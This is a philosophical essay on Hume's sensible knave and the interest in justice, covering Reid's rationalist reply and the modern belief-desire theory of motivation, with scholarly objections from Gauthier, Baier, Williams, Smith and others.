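A person who can tell which acts are vicious but feels no disapproval of them lacks the feeling that, on Hume's account, gives morality its influence. Hume describes someone like this at the end of the second *Enquiry* (M 9.22–25) and calls him a "sensible knave", where "sensible" means level-headed. The knave keeps the rules of honesty most of the time and breaks them when he can safely gain by it. Hume had claimed that no preference, however strange, is contrary to reason, and the knave's preferences are ordinary. He wants money and a good reputation, as most people do, and he reasons well about how to get them.

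### Why honesty is the hard case

In *Conclusion*, the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether people who care about their own happiness will do best by practising every moral duty. He says a theory of morals is useful only if it can show that its duties are "the true interest of each individual". He thinks this is easy to show for most virtues. Heavy drinking is a vice only because it does harm, so nobody needs a proof that temperance is in their interest, and nobody wants to be bad company. Generosity seems to cost more, but Hume replies that everyone spends money on some desire, and that even a miser who hoards it has spent it on his avarice. He then asks the reader to imagine choosing which desires to have. Benevolence is pleasant to feel and remember, and other people like us for it, whereas they envy us when our ambitions succeed.

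Hume makes an exception, "perhaps", for justice, by which he means mainly respect for property and the keeping of promises. He calls justice an artificial virtue because it depends on a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubted that benevolence could sufficiently overcome people's normal desire for possessions, so he needed another explanation of why they respect one another's property.

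Hume's explanation begins with interest. In an example from the *Treatise* (T 3.2.5.8), two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together, but without promises they can rely on, neither trusts the other to return the favour, so they work alone and lose their crops. *Hume's knave and the interests of justice* (Baldwin 2004) divides the account into two stages. People first set up practices such as property and promising out of interest, and later come to approve of them morally.

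The benefits of honesty come from the whole practice, not from each honest act (T 3.2.2.22). Suppose a nurse repays a loan to a rich miser who had forgotten about it. She is poorer, and he hardly notices. But if people repaid loans only when repayment did some good, nobody would lend. Kindness is different, because a single kind act usually helps someone even if nobody else is kind.

This difference gives the knave his opportunity. He agrees that society would collapse if everyone stole, but he knows that most people won't, and that he can steal "without causing any considerable breach in the social union". Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, adds that the knave doesn't set a bad example, since nobody finds out. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) points out that Hume thought the rules of property lapse in extreme need, so a starving man who takes bread isn't unjust, and the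 knave is someone who cheats without needing to.

### What cheating is worth

Suppose an accountant can overcharge a client by 100 pounds. There is a 2 per cent chance that someone will find out, in which case he must return the money and will lose trust worth 2,000 pounds to him in future work. On average, cheating is worth

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 98 − 40 = 58 pounds.

If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p*, which simplifies to 100 − 2,100*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 100/2,100, or about 4.8 per cent. So the accountant should be honest whenever the risk is 5 per cent or more, and if most of his chances to cheat are riskier than that, honesty will nearly always be his best policy. The knave agrees, so he follows the general rule and, in Hume's words, "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

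Harsher consequences reduce the number of exceptions but don't eliminate them. If discovery cost 5,000 pounds, cheating would lose 2 pounds on average at a 2 per cent risk, but would still gain 49 at a 1 per cent risk. When there is no risk, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

Now suppose the accountant would feel remorse whether or not anyone found out. Because this cost is certain, it comes straight off the total:

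| Cost of remorse | Value of cheating at 2% risk | Value of cheating at no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 100 |
| 80 | −22 | 20 |
| 150 | −92 | −50 |

In the safe case, cheating is a loss only for someone whose remorse outweighs the 100 pounds gained. The knave feels no remorse, so his net gain is still 100 pounds.

Treating remorse as a drawback to be weighed against the gains of dishonesty makes the calculation easy, but it misdescribes honest people, most of whom would never calculate in this way. Someone who refrained from stealing only to avoid feeling bad afterwards would welcome a pill that removed the feeling. Hume says that honest people have an "antipathy to treachery and roguery", an aversion to the act itself.

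### Hume's replies

Hume first concedes that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult to find any" that satisfies him. "If his heart rebel not against such pernicious maxims", he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we can expect him to act accordingly. Pigden takes this to mean that no argument will convince the knave, and that seems right. It also follows from what Hume says about reason, since the knave has no false belief to correct and may know that other people would disapprove of what he does. Pigden points out that defining rationality to include a concern for one's own long-term good makes no difference, because the knave has that concern.

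Hume then says that peace of mind and a satisfactory review of one's own conduct are "very requisite to happiness". This gives honest people a good reason to stay honest, since cheating would make them miserable, but it gives the knave none, because his conduct doesn't trouble him. Pigden notices how carefully Hume qualifies the claim. The antipathy to treachery outweighs profit in "all ingenuous natures", and every honest man will cherish integrity if he "feels the importance" of it. With these qualifications, the claim is nearly a tautology, because it covers only people who already care more about honesty than money. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* makes a related objection, that the question is whether to have a conscience at all, not how to avoid upsetting an existing one.

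Hume's next reply is the only one that the knave has to take seriously on his own terms. He says that knaves mean to "cheat with moderation and secrecy", but eventually give in to a great temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. The accountant's sum left out this risk. Suppose that each small fraud makes him bolder, adding 3 percentage points to the chance that he will later commit a reckless one and lose the 2,000 pounds. The expected loss is then 60 pounds, which is more than the gain of 58.

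Whether this happens depends on the accountant. Someone with the strength of mind that Hume admired, whose calm desires usually prevail over his violent ones, could cheat for years without getting carried away. So the reply can't show that knavery is never in the knave's interest, and Pigden rightly says that the failures of overconfident knaves don't count against cautious ones. The reply works better as advice for people who are tempted to cheat but can't be sure how disciplined they are. They will probably do better to rule out cheating than to consider each opportunity.

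Finally, Hume argues that even knaves who are never caught are "the greatest dupes", because they have given up the enjoyment of their own good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He adds that the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and the beauties of nature, cost almost nothing. This may persuade someone who wants money for luxuries, but a knave may need it for rent or for free time to study, and he can enjoy conversation as much as anyone. Of the pleasures Hume lists, cheating necessarily deprives him only of the peaceful contemplation of his own conduct, which he doesn't miss.

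George Gleig, who wrote on moral philosophy for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, described a harder case in 1797, which Pigden quotes. A knave secretly robs a miser who never uses his hoard, harms nobody by it, and gives some of the money to the poor. The thief's benevolence and self-interest both favour the theft. An honest reader who would still refuse to steal in this case can't be refusing simply out of kindness, so the refusal must come from a regard for property itself.

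Gleig thought that only religion could supply an adequate motive in such cases, and William Paley and William Belsham made similar complaints. In the accountant's sum, a God who sees everything and punishes theft makes discovery certain. Pigden answers that this would show at most that it would be bad if the knave were rational, not that he is irrational. Hume's own practical remedy was to design governments as if every man were a knave, although he thought this false of most people. A well-run audit similarly makes discovery more likely without changing the knave's desires.

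Hume was probably too optimistic in thinking that justice is the only exception. Pigden compares Hume's knave with Mr Elliot in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, whom the narrator and other characters repeatedly call sensible. Mr Elliot sponges off his friends the Smiths when he is poor, encourages the extravagance that ruins them, and refuses to help Mrs Smith when she is widowed. He steals nothing and breaks no contract, and he ends the novel rich, with a title to inherit. Hume expected people who treat others badly to suffer from a bad reputation, but Pigden says that charm or social rank can protect them, particularly when their victims are poor.

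### Whether the knave exposes a flaw in the theory

An individual who can't be argued into honesty need not be a problem for a theory of what honesty is. David Gauthier thinks that this one is, because of another of Hume's claims. Hume says that no action can be virtuous unless human nature contains some motive for it "distinct from the sense of its morality" (T 3.2.1.7). For example, parents look after their children out of affection, and we approve of the affection. The problem for justice runs roughly as follows:

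1. An act is virtuous only if people have some motive for it besides the thought that it is their duty.
2. In the case of justice, that other motive is self-interest, once people have seen that they gain more by keeping the rules than by grabbing what they can.
3. The knave shows that self-interest sometimes favours breaking the rules.
4. So in those cases people have no motive for justice besides the thought that it is their duty, and just acts are not virtuous.

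Gauthier therefore sees the knave as an objection to Hume's theory. On his reading, people keep the rules in such cases because they wrongly suppose that doing so serves their interest, and moral approval of justice depends on this mistake. If so, a clear-headed person who read Hume would lose the motive to keep the rules. Gauthier concludes, in words that Baier quotes, that human society "lacks any moral foundation". *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) reports his suspicion that Hume realised this and tried to hide it, along with Marcia Baron's earlier view that Hume was telling a noble lie. Other scholars defend Hume by arguing that he must have quietly dropped or restricted one of the claims that cause the problem.

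Annette Baier (1992) replied in *Artificial Virtues and the Equally Sensible Non-Knaves* that Gauthier looks at everything from the knave's side. She argues that for someone who has the other virtues Hume describes, being just brings more good than judicious cheating. Baier denies that there is any neutral, purely rational standpoint from which to decide whether the knave or the honest person has the correct idea of self-interest, so she thinks "Hume's reply to the knave is exactly what it should be". She accuses Gauthier of separating Hume's account of justice from his account of human nature and the natural virtues, and then complaining that it has no foundation.

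Baier is right that an honest person who turns down a safe theft need not be making a mistake. If someone values an open life more than 100 pounds, no fact about money shows that they are wrong to do so. But this makes "true interest" depend on what a person already values, and Hume set out to show that every duty is the true interest of *each* individual. On Baier's reading, he shows this only for people who already have the right values.

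It is also unclear whether Baier's reply solves the problem about motives. Suppose an honest woman finds a wallet in an empty street and returns it. If she is moved only by the thought that keeping it would be wrong, Hume still lacks the separate motive he demanded. If she wants to be someone who can be open with others about her dealings, that is a separate motive, but she probably has it because her upbringing taught her to value honesty. Hume could accept such a motive, since he never claimed that the motives behind justice were untaught, and although he thought they began in self-interest, he did not claim that they had to remain self-interested.

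Baldwin defends Hume's original account more directly. He argues that the passage about the knave neither signals nor requires any important change to the account in the *Treatise*, and that if anything is wrong with that account, it isn't free riding. He treats the knave as an exception to the rule that most people are honest. This seems a reasonable answer to how justice arose, because a convention can survive a few cheats, but it doesn't help with the hardest case, a knave whose secret is safe. According to *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave*, Baldwin admits that the motives he describes give people reason to avoid injustice only when others will know about it.

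That article draws the bleakest conclusion about Hume's sincerity. It argues that his case for justice, which rests on the greater pleasure and security of a modest, cultivated life, fails. It also argues that Hume knew this but offered the case because it is generally true and does some good. Hume gives this reading some support in the same section, where he says that truths harmful to society "will yield to errors, which are salutary and advantageous" (M 9.14). But if Hume had wanted to hide the weakness of his argument, he would hardly have invented the knave, given him such a good speech and then admitted that he couldn't answer him.

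### Whether the knave has a reason he doesn't recognise

One might say that the knave has a reason to be honest whether or not he cares about honesty. In his 1979 paper *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams denied that anyone has reasons of this kind. His main example comes from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family says that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they wouldn't withdraw this if they learned that nothing he cares about gives him one. Williams calls the reason they are claiming external, whereas an internal reason depends on what he calls the person's motivational set.

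On Williams's view, people can want to do something without having a reason to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. The motivational set also includes loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires, and people can discover new reasons by using their imagination. If vividly picturing the client's distress would make the accountant reluctant to cheat, he may already have an internal reason not to.

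Williams's argument against external reasons is, in outline:

1. If someone has a reason to do something, they must be able to do it for that reason, and the reason would then explain why they did it.
2. Nothing explains what a person does unless it can motivate that person.
3. So if Owen has a reason to enlist, he must be able to become motivated to enlist by thinking correctly about what to do.
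4. But thinking about what to do has to start from something he already cares about, and nothing he cares about leads to the army.
5. So Owen has no reason to enlist.

If this is right, and if nothing the knave cares about leads to honesty, he has no reason to be honest in the safe case. We can still condemn him. Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and sees no reason to stop, and said that we can call him ungrateful, selfish or brutal. But we can't truthfully tell him that he has overlooked a reason.

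Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, argues that Hume would have disagreed with Williams. Hume thought some people judge poems better than others because they have more practice, make more comparisons and are less prejudiced. Dorsey thinks Hume applied the same standard of taste to what people want. On this reading, the knave who prefers trinkets to a good character has bad taste, so he has a reason to be just even though he has no motive to be. Dorsey's example is a racist who could save Africa from starvation by giving up a lollipop and refuses. It seems natural to say he has a reason to give it up.

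This interpretation explains why Hume calls successful knaves dupes, and it lets him criticise them without attributing a false belief to them. But it is hard to see why other people's better taste should give the knave a reason. He can agree that refined judges would despise him and still not care. Dorsey quotes a passage from Hume's essay "The Sceptic" in which Hume says he wouldn't know what arguments to use on someone with no relish for virtue. Dorsey can say that a person may have a reason even if no argument would persuade them. Williams would answer that a consideration isn't a reason for someone if it couldn't move them even after perfect reflection.

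Korsgaard makes a stronger reply, which she also makes to Hume, that doubts about whether reason can move people depend on doubts about what it requires. If a principle of reason forbids cheating, anyone who can reason about what to do can be moved by it, and that ability is part of everyone's motivational set. The knave can then reason his way to honesty. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines several newer arguments for Williams's conclusion and finds that none establishes it.

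Korsgaard still has to produce the principle. A natural candidate, in the spirit of Kant, is that people should not follow a policy that works only because others don't follow it. The knave's policy violates this principle, since he can profit from trust only if other people are trustworthy. Tasset (2011), in *De ladrones y reglas*, finds the knave's position incoherent on similar grounds, because the knave would have no argument against another knave who made an exception at his expense. But the knave doesn't claim a right to cheat. He can consistently hope that others will be honest, lock his own doors, and cheat when it is safe. He has no argument that would make other people approve of him, but he doesn't need their approval as long as they don't find out.

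## Thomas Reid's reply

Hume admitted that he had no argument that would make the sensible knave honest. Thomas Reid (1710–1796) thought this was because Hume had left out the most important part of reason. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788, Essay III, Part III), Reid argued that people need reason to form the ideas of their good over a whole life and of their duty, and that once they have these ideas, they care about their good and their duty as ends in themselves. In the book's last chapter, he defended the related claim that moral approval includes a judgement, which can be true or false.

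### Three kinds of principle

In Reid's vocabulary, a principle of action is whatever incites someone to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* explains it as the last answer to the question "Why did you act?", so wanting something only as a means doesn't count. Reid sorts the principles by what they require of the mind:

| Principle | Needs will and intention | Needs judgement | Examples |
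|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | No | No | A baby's crying when hurt, a habit |
| Animal | Yes | No | Hunger, the desire for esteem, love for one's children, resentment |
| Rational | Yes | Yes | Concern for one's good on the whole, regard for duty |

Reid doesn't use "animal" as an insult, since he thinks the motives in this class are good and necessary parts of human nature.

Reid says nobody ever denied that reason finds the means to our ends. He objects to Hume's view that taste or feeling, never reason, settles "the preference due to one end above another".

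Reid imagines a being with human understanding and self-control but only animal motives. It could foresee distant consequences, choose a main end for its life and plan how to reach it. Reid admits that it might look much like a large part of mankind. Without self-control, he thinks, it would be like a ship with no crew, kind or spiteful depending on its impulses at the time. Hume could reply that the being with self-control is close to his own picture of a person, whose reason serves the passions and who has one passion settled enough to govern the rest. So Reid has to show that people also have motives that are not animal.

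### From a child's desires to a whole life

Reid's argument that concern for one's good is a rational principle runs:

1. Young children measure good only by what they want now, and evil only by what they dislike now. Each desire has its own object and takes no account of consequences.
2. As people grow up, they remember how earlier choices turned out and learn to predict. They find that they paid too much for some things they eagerly wanted, and that some unpleasant things, such as nasty medicines, did them good.
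3. They correct their first notions and form the idea of what is good on the whole. This is whatever "brings more good than ill" when they count all its foreseeable consequences over their whole existence.
4. Only a being with reason can form this idea.
5. As soon as people have the idea, their constitution leads them to seek what is good on the whole and avoid what is bad.
6. So they have acquired a motive that only a reasoning being can have, and "rational principle" is the proper name for it.

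Reid adds that this motive ought to prevail over animal desires whenever they conflict, which he considers too evident to need proof.

Elsewhere Reid tells of a monkey that got drunk, burnt its foot in the fire and became severely ill, and would never again drink anything but water. He thinks this is as far as an animal's mind can go. The monkey avoids something that once hurt it, but it can't do what a woman does when she gives up drink at thirty because she has considered what the next forty years would be like.

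Hume could accept almost all of this. The last step is doubtful, because a motive may require reasoning without being a product of reason. Nobody can dread inflation without understanding a good deal about money, but the dread still seems to be ordinary fear. Reid himself says that gratitude requires the opinion that someone has done us a favour, and resentment the opinion that someone has injured us, yet he counts both among the animal principles. So he can't think that dependence on a judgement is enough to make a motive rational.

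Reid has a better way to distinguish reason from passion. A man who resents an insult has an opinion about the insult, but his resentment includes no opinion about whether revenge is worth having. Concern for one's good on the whole does involve judging whether revenge, or the object of any other desire, is worth having. Reid assigns such judgements to practical reason, and judgements of truth and falsehood in theoretical matters to speculative reason. Millgram accused Hume of excluding this kind of practical reasoning without argument.

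Hume might answer that the judgements Reid describes are ordinary predictions, since whether revenge will make the man happier than forgiveness is a question about causes and effects. Reid also needs the judgement that the man should prefer the greater good, but Hume holds that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason. Reid supports this judgement by saying that everyone calls preferring the lesser good foolish. That is good evidence of what people think, but Hume knowingly disagreed with them.

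### Duty and its authority

Reid thinks concern for our own good would be a poor guide if it were our only one. Most people can't see far enough ahead to apply it. Someone who does good only for his own sake deserves no gratitude, and he will probably be anxious, because it is harder to work out what will make him happy than what his duty is.

Duty is therefore a separate end. Reid thinks we can define it only by synonyms, such as what we ought to do, but he is sure that it differs from interest. If a man of honour cared only about his reputation, he "would not deserve to be trusted in the dark", since, like the sensible knave, he would have no aversion to cheating when nobody could find out.

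Reid says we learn which acts are duties through a moral sense. He takes the name from Shaftesbury and Hutcheson, but thinks philosophers have misunderstood what senses do. Hearing gives us sensations of sound, but it also lets us judge that one note is louder than another. Likewise, the moral sense gives us both the idea of wrongness and the judgement that a particular act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid's Ethics* therefore places him with neither the rationalists nor the sentimentalists, who based morality on feeling.

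Reid thinks moral reasoning starts from principles that people see to be true without proof. One is that we ought not to do to others what we would think wrong if they did it to us in similar circumstances. Reid concedes that nobody can argue a man into accepting this if he can't see it when he is calm and thinking seriously. We might persuade him that following the rule is in his interest, but that wouldn't convince him that it is his duty. Reasoning with him about duty would be like reasoning with a blind man about colour. So Reid has no better argument to offer the knave than Hume had. But unlike Hume, he thinks that a knave who really sees nothing wrong in cheating has failed to see a truth.

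Reid also distinguishes the strength of a motive from its authority. He writes of conscience: "Other principles of action may have more strength, but this only has authority." A referee may be the weakest person on the pitch and still have the right to send off the strongest player. Hume distinguishes a passion's strength from its violence but has no counterpart to authority, except perhaps the approval we feel for people whose calm passions prevail. Reid can say that a man who gave in to his strongest desire made a mistake, even if he never regrets it.

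But Hume holds that only a contrary impulse can oppose an impulse, so he will ask how conscience could ever win if it is weaker than a craving. Reid rejects Hume's principle. Being subject to a passion, he says, is like being pushed out of one's place, while following a reason is like being persuaded to leave it. Arguments produce only "a cool conviction of what we ought to do", so it is up to the person whether to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Reid, the person is the cause of a free action and rational motives work like advice. Reid's example of duty acting alone is a judge who decides between two strangers purely from a regard for justice.

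Reid's account lets reason oppose passion without becoming another passion, but it limits what he can explain. If two people have the same convictions and cravings and only one gives in, Reid can say only that they chose differently, and Hume would ask what made them do so. Reid can fairly reply that calling the winning motive the strongest may explain nothing.

Reid denies that duty and one's good on the whole can really conflict, because a wise and benevolent God governs the world and nobody will lose in the end by doing right. Reid sees no remedy for an atheist who believes that virtue will make him unhappy, and says such a man must decide "whether it be best to be a fool or a knave". Reid therefore offers a nonbeliever less help than Hume, who at least argued that most people would be happier honest.

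### The charge about words

Reid's best-known criticism is that Hume reaches his conclusion by misusing words. Reid says that in ordinary speech a passion is an agitation of the mind, like a storm at sea, that makes it hard to think clearly or control ourselves. Someone who has suffered an injury may judge it coolly and consider how to get redress, which Reid calls resentment without passion. If he becomes so agitated that he can think of nothing but revenge, his resentment has become a passion. Hume uses the word "passion" for both states and for every other motive.

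Reid agrees that reason serves the passions if we call every motive a passion and use "reason" only for the power of finding means to ends. He thinks this claim shocks readers only because they take the words in their usual senses. According to Reid, Hume changes those meanings in two ways. Hume counts the concern for one's good on the whole as a passion, though people in every age have called it reason. He also removes from reason the power to discern that good, "making the least important part of reason to be the whole".

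The complaint about Hume's rhetoric is partly fair. He could have written that reasoning never moves anyone who has no desires, which would have alarmed fewer people than calling reason a slave. But he told readers that passions can be almost imperceptible, so he didn't deceive them about what he meant.

Common usage also does not settle what goes on in people's minds, just as the word "sunset" does not settle whether the sun moves. Hume had already explained the usage by saying that people mistake calm passions for reason because both are quiet. Reid answers that the concern for our good resembles reason in more than its calmness, since it "implies real judgment in all its operations". The dispute then shifts from words to whether the judgement itself motivates us or only accompanies a desire that does.

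### Whether approval is a judgement

In the last chapter of the *Essays*, Reid argues that moral approval includes both a judgement that someone acted well and a pleasant feeling that results from it. Unlike a feeling such as a toothache, a judgement such as the belief that the sun is larger than the earth must be true or false.

Part of Reid's evidence is about how feelings change. Suppose he admires a man who exerts himself nobly in a good cause. If someone persuades him that the man was bribed, his admiration and pleasure vanish at once. This shows that the feeling depends on a belief about the man's motive, but Hume agreed that we must know the facts before we approve. Reid needs to show that we also judge that acting from such a motive is good, and the example would turn out the same if we had only a feeling at that point.

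His argument from language is stronger. He contrasts "He did well and worthily" with "The man's conduct gave me a very agreeable feeling". The first is about the man, and the second is about the speaker. A listener can contradict the first without giving offence, since people often disagree, but contradicting the second accuses the speaker of lying about his own feelings. So the two sentences can't mean the same thing. This counts heavily against the reading of Hume on which calling an act vicious only reports one's own disapproval. It is weaker against emotivists, who say that moral words express a feeling without reporting it, and against the reading on which a vicious act is one that tends to arouse disapproval in suitable observers.

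Hume had argued in the second *Enquiry* that once we know all the circumstances of an act, the understanding has no further role and only feeling remains. Reid applies this to a court. On Hume's view, a judge who has heard all the evidence has nothing left to do except feel that one side is right, so "he ought to be called a feeler". But the judge still has to decide whether the plaintiff has a just claim. Legal judges have laws to apply, so Reid's comparison works only if there are moral principles that the understanding can apply in the same way. Reid thinks there are, and that they are self-evident.

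Reid accepts Hume's regress of ends but denies that ultimate ends are therefore independent of the intellect. People may act from gratitude, or from respect for a worthy character, with no further end, and both motives depend on judgements. But his examples show only that a judgement can arouse an ultimate desire, and Hume allowed that beliefs arouse passions.

Hume asks which relation reason perceives in a wrong act. Reid answers that obligation is itself a relation, between a person and an action in that person's power. Trees and stones cannot stand in this relation, so Hume's oak and sapling are not a counterexample. When Hume asks how an "ought" can follow from relations of a different kind, Reid replies that the first principles of morals don't follow from anything. This avoids the bad inference, but it relies on principles that Hume would say come from feeling rather than reason.

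### Whether a mind could understand and not care

Reid thought that the ancient quarrel between the Stoics, who wanted to eliminate the passions, and Aristotle's followers, the Peripatetics, who wanted reason to govern them, was mostly verbal, because the two schools meant different things by "passion". His own quarrel with Hume may also look verbal. Reid says that people acquire the idea of their good by reasoning and that their constitution then leads them to seek it. Hume can say that human beings have a general appetite for good, usually a calm passion, and that reasoning shows them where their good lies. Both would predict that the woman who gives up drink will be tempted, will think of the next forty years, and will sometimes give in. If Reid means only that human beings are made this way, he and Hume disagree about little more than whether to call this motive a passion.

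But Reid also makes a claim that Hume could not accept. He is "very apt to think", with the Welsh philosopher and minister Richard Price, that the desire for good is necessarily connected with being intelligent, so that it would be a contradiction for a thinking being "to have the notion of good without the desire of it". He suspects there may be other such connections between understanding and the best motives, which our minds are too weak to discover, and believes they hold in God. Such connections would answer Hume's demand for proof that knowledge of virtue must move every rational will, since we can rule out a contradiction without experience of all minds.

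Price's claim is about desire, not conduct, so people who act against their own good are not counterexamples to it. Reid describes a man tormented by a misfortune he can't remedy. The man knows he would be happier if he stopped thinking about it, yet he thinks of hardly anything else. Reid says the man still wishes to be happy, but the event draws his attention with a force he can't or doesn't resist.

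A counterexample would be someone who has the idea of good but no desire at all for what is good. Whether such a person is possible depends on what the idea contains. Reid says that whatever makes a man happier or more perfect is good. If "happier" just describes how a life will feel, there seems to be no contradiction in knowing which life will be happier and not caring. Parfit's imaginary man, for example, knows exactly how much an operation next Tuesday will hurt and is indifferent to it. If the idea of good includes the thought that the thing is worth pursuing, a contradiction is more plausible, because it is odd to think something worth pursuing and feel no inclination towards it. But then a Humean can say that the indifferent man knows every fact about his future and lacks only this extra thought, which may be nothing more than the desire itself.

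Even if Reid proved that having the idea of good without the desire for it is a contradiction, that wouldn't show that the idea produces the desire. Hume held that nobody can have an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one, but it doesn't follow that the idea causes the tasting. Perhaps only creatures that already want things can form the idea of good. Reid tells his story about childhood to show that the general desire comes after the idea. But the child already dislikes pain, and on Hume's account it could come to care about the future by learning to foresee pains and disliking those too.

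Reid makes a weaker claim about duty. He says that moral judgements are by nature accompanied by feelings, unlike the "dry and unaffecting" judgements we make in theoretical matters. But he also says that we can't conceive a greater depravity than "to see and acknowledge worth without feeling any respect to it". Calling such a person depraved suggests that he could exist, whereas Price claimed that a person indifferent to his own good is impossible. Reid also allows that some beings can't conceive moral truths at all, just as some can't follow mathematics. So he can agree with Hume that a being might reason well about everything else and care nothing for duty. But Hume thinks this being lacks only a feeling, while Reid thinks it also lacks the ability to see something true. The difference mattered to Reid because he thought that if approval is only a feeling, a change in the structure of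 our minds could turn vice into virtue.

Reid's comparison of the moral sense with sight suggests a test. A blind man can find out that sighted people detect something he can't by handing the same coloured cards to several of them separately and checking whether their answers agree. A being with no moral sense could question people separately about cruelty and would find considerable agreement. Hume would also expect this agreement, because he thought human beings share a moral sense by nature, and people who are built alike will agree in what they feel as well as in what they see.

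## The modern belief-desire theory of motivation

Reid thought that people who see that an act is their duty can do it for that reason alone, whatever they want. Philosophers who side with Hume today usually answer with the belief-desire theory, also called the Humean theory of motivation, which is more exact than Hume's own.

### What the theory claims

The standard statement comes from Michael Smith, whose puzzle about moral judgement includes the theory as one of its three claims. For Smith, something is a person's motivating reason to φ if and only if it consists of a desire to ψ and a suitably related belief that they would ψ if they were to φ. The Greek letters stand for any two actions. If a woman walks to the corner shop because she wants to buy milk, φ is walking to the shop and ψ is buying milk. She must also connect the desire and the belief in her mind. A man may want to send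 his sister a birthday card and know that the kiosk he passes every day sells cards, yet walk past because he never connects the two.

The theory concerns what moves people to act, not what counts in favour of their acts. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, retells Smith's example of a man who wants to buy a Picasso but doesn't know that the painting in front of him is one. On Smith's view, the man has a normative reason to buy the painting but no motivating reason.

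The modern theory differs from Hume's in several ways. Modern Humeans think desires have content, which Hume denied of passions. Smith's formula doesn't specify where desires come from, whereas Hume traced most of them to pleasure and pain. Hume was making a claim about what causes action, but some of his successors think their theory follows from the concept of action.

### Davidson on reasons and causes

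The theory owes its modern form to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). When it appeared, many philosophers denied that reasons could be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have said that when we explain Gilbert's kneeling by his decision to propose to Gertrude, we are not naming a cause.

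One argument for this view was that giving a reason redescribes the action. Once we learn that a driver raised an arm in order to signal, we see the movement as part of a familiar practice, and we seem to need no cause to explain it. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but pointed out that we also redescribe things by their causes, as when we call an injury a burn. He added that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman goes to her uncle's funeral wanting both to pay her respects and to ask a rich cousin for a loan. Either desire would make sense of her going, but perhaps she went only because of the loan. Davidson thought that treating reasons as causes explains the difference between the reason she acted on and the one she merely had, and that his opponents could not explain it.

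Davidson called the two states that explain an action, a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind, its primary reason. A primary reason explains an action only under a particular description. When Davidson flips a switch to turn on the light, he also alerts a prowler that he is at home. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his wish for light explains only why he flipped the switch.

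Davidson's "pro attitudes" cover much more than desires in the ordinary sense. He includes urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions, as far as these are attitudes towards some kind of action. He also includes a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, even if the man never thinks it would be worth doing. Reid's regard for duty would presumably count too. A rationalist could therefore accept Davidson's theory and add that reason supplies some of the attitudes. Smith tried to show that pro attitudes have to be desires.

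### Direction of fit and Smith's argument

Smith's argument relies on a contrast that Elizabeth Anscombe drew in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain the same words. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record. Later philosophers compared beliefs to the record and desires to the list, and called this a difference in direction of fit.

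Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used this contrast to argue that every motivating reason includes a desire. He repeated the argument in *The Moral Problem*:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

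Suppose a woman is driving to a port to catch the 6.10 ferry. She is acting for a reason, so she is trying to bring something about, and so she has a goal. The fact that she isn't on the ferry yet means that she has to keep driving, not that she has made a mistake. If she had believed that she was on the ferry, seeing the road would have shown her that she was wrong.

Smith knew that "the world must fit" was a metaphor, and he explained it through what beliefs and desires tend to do. When it appears to someone that something is not so, a belief that it is so "tends to go out of existence", whereas a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. When the driver sees the road, she would lose a belief that she was on the ferry, but she keeps her desire to be on it and goes on driving.

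Unlike Hume's argument from the two kinds of reasoning, this argument, if it works, doesn't depend on a list of what reason can discover. Even if Clarke and Reid were right that people know moral truths, that knowledge would be a belief, so on Smith's view it could not supply a goal.

### Whether beliefs and desires differ in this way

Several philosophers have found beliefs and desires that don't behave as Smith describes. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe Fred, who remains sure that it will not rain even when he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Similarly, someone certain that two and two make four will not give up this belief whatever appears to him. Sobel and Copp also describe a desire that doesn't fit Smith's account. Sue is a fair-weather fan who wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win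 only until they start losing. Smith's test seems to classify Fred's belief as a desire that it not rain, and Sue's desire as a belief that her team would win.

Smith said only that beliefs *tend* to disappear. Law (2007) explains on Smith's behalf in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that sugar is soluble even if a particular lump fails to dissolve because the water is already full of sugar. Fred's stubbornness may likewise be stopping a tendency that his belief still has. But Law thinks that some beliefs lack the tendency altogether. A teacher draws two lines of equal length, measures them, and then adds arrowheads that make one look longer. He has a perception with the content that the lines are unequal, but his belief that they are equal has no tendency to disappear.

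Sobel and Copp show that Smith can't fix his definition of belief by saying that beliefs disappear when people perceive that they are false, rather than when they merely seem false. Nobody perceives that a road is wet without believing that it is wet, so the definition would be circular. If a perception is only an appearance, though, the definition is wrong, because an experienced driver who sees a shimmering puddle on a hot road has no tendency to think that the road is wet.

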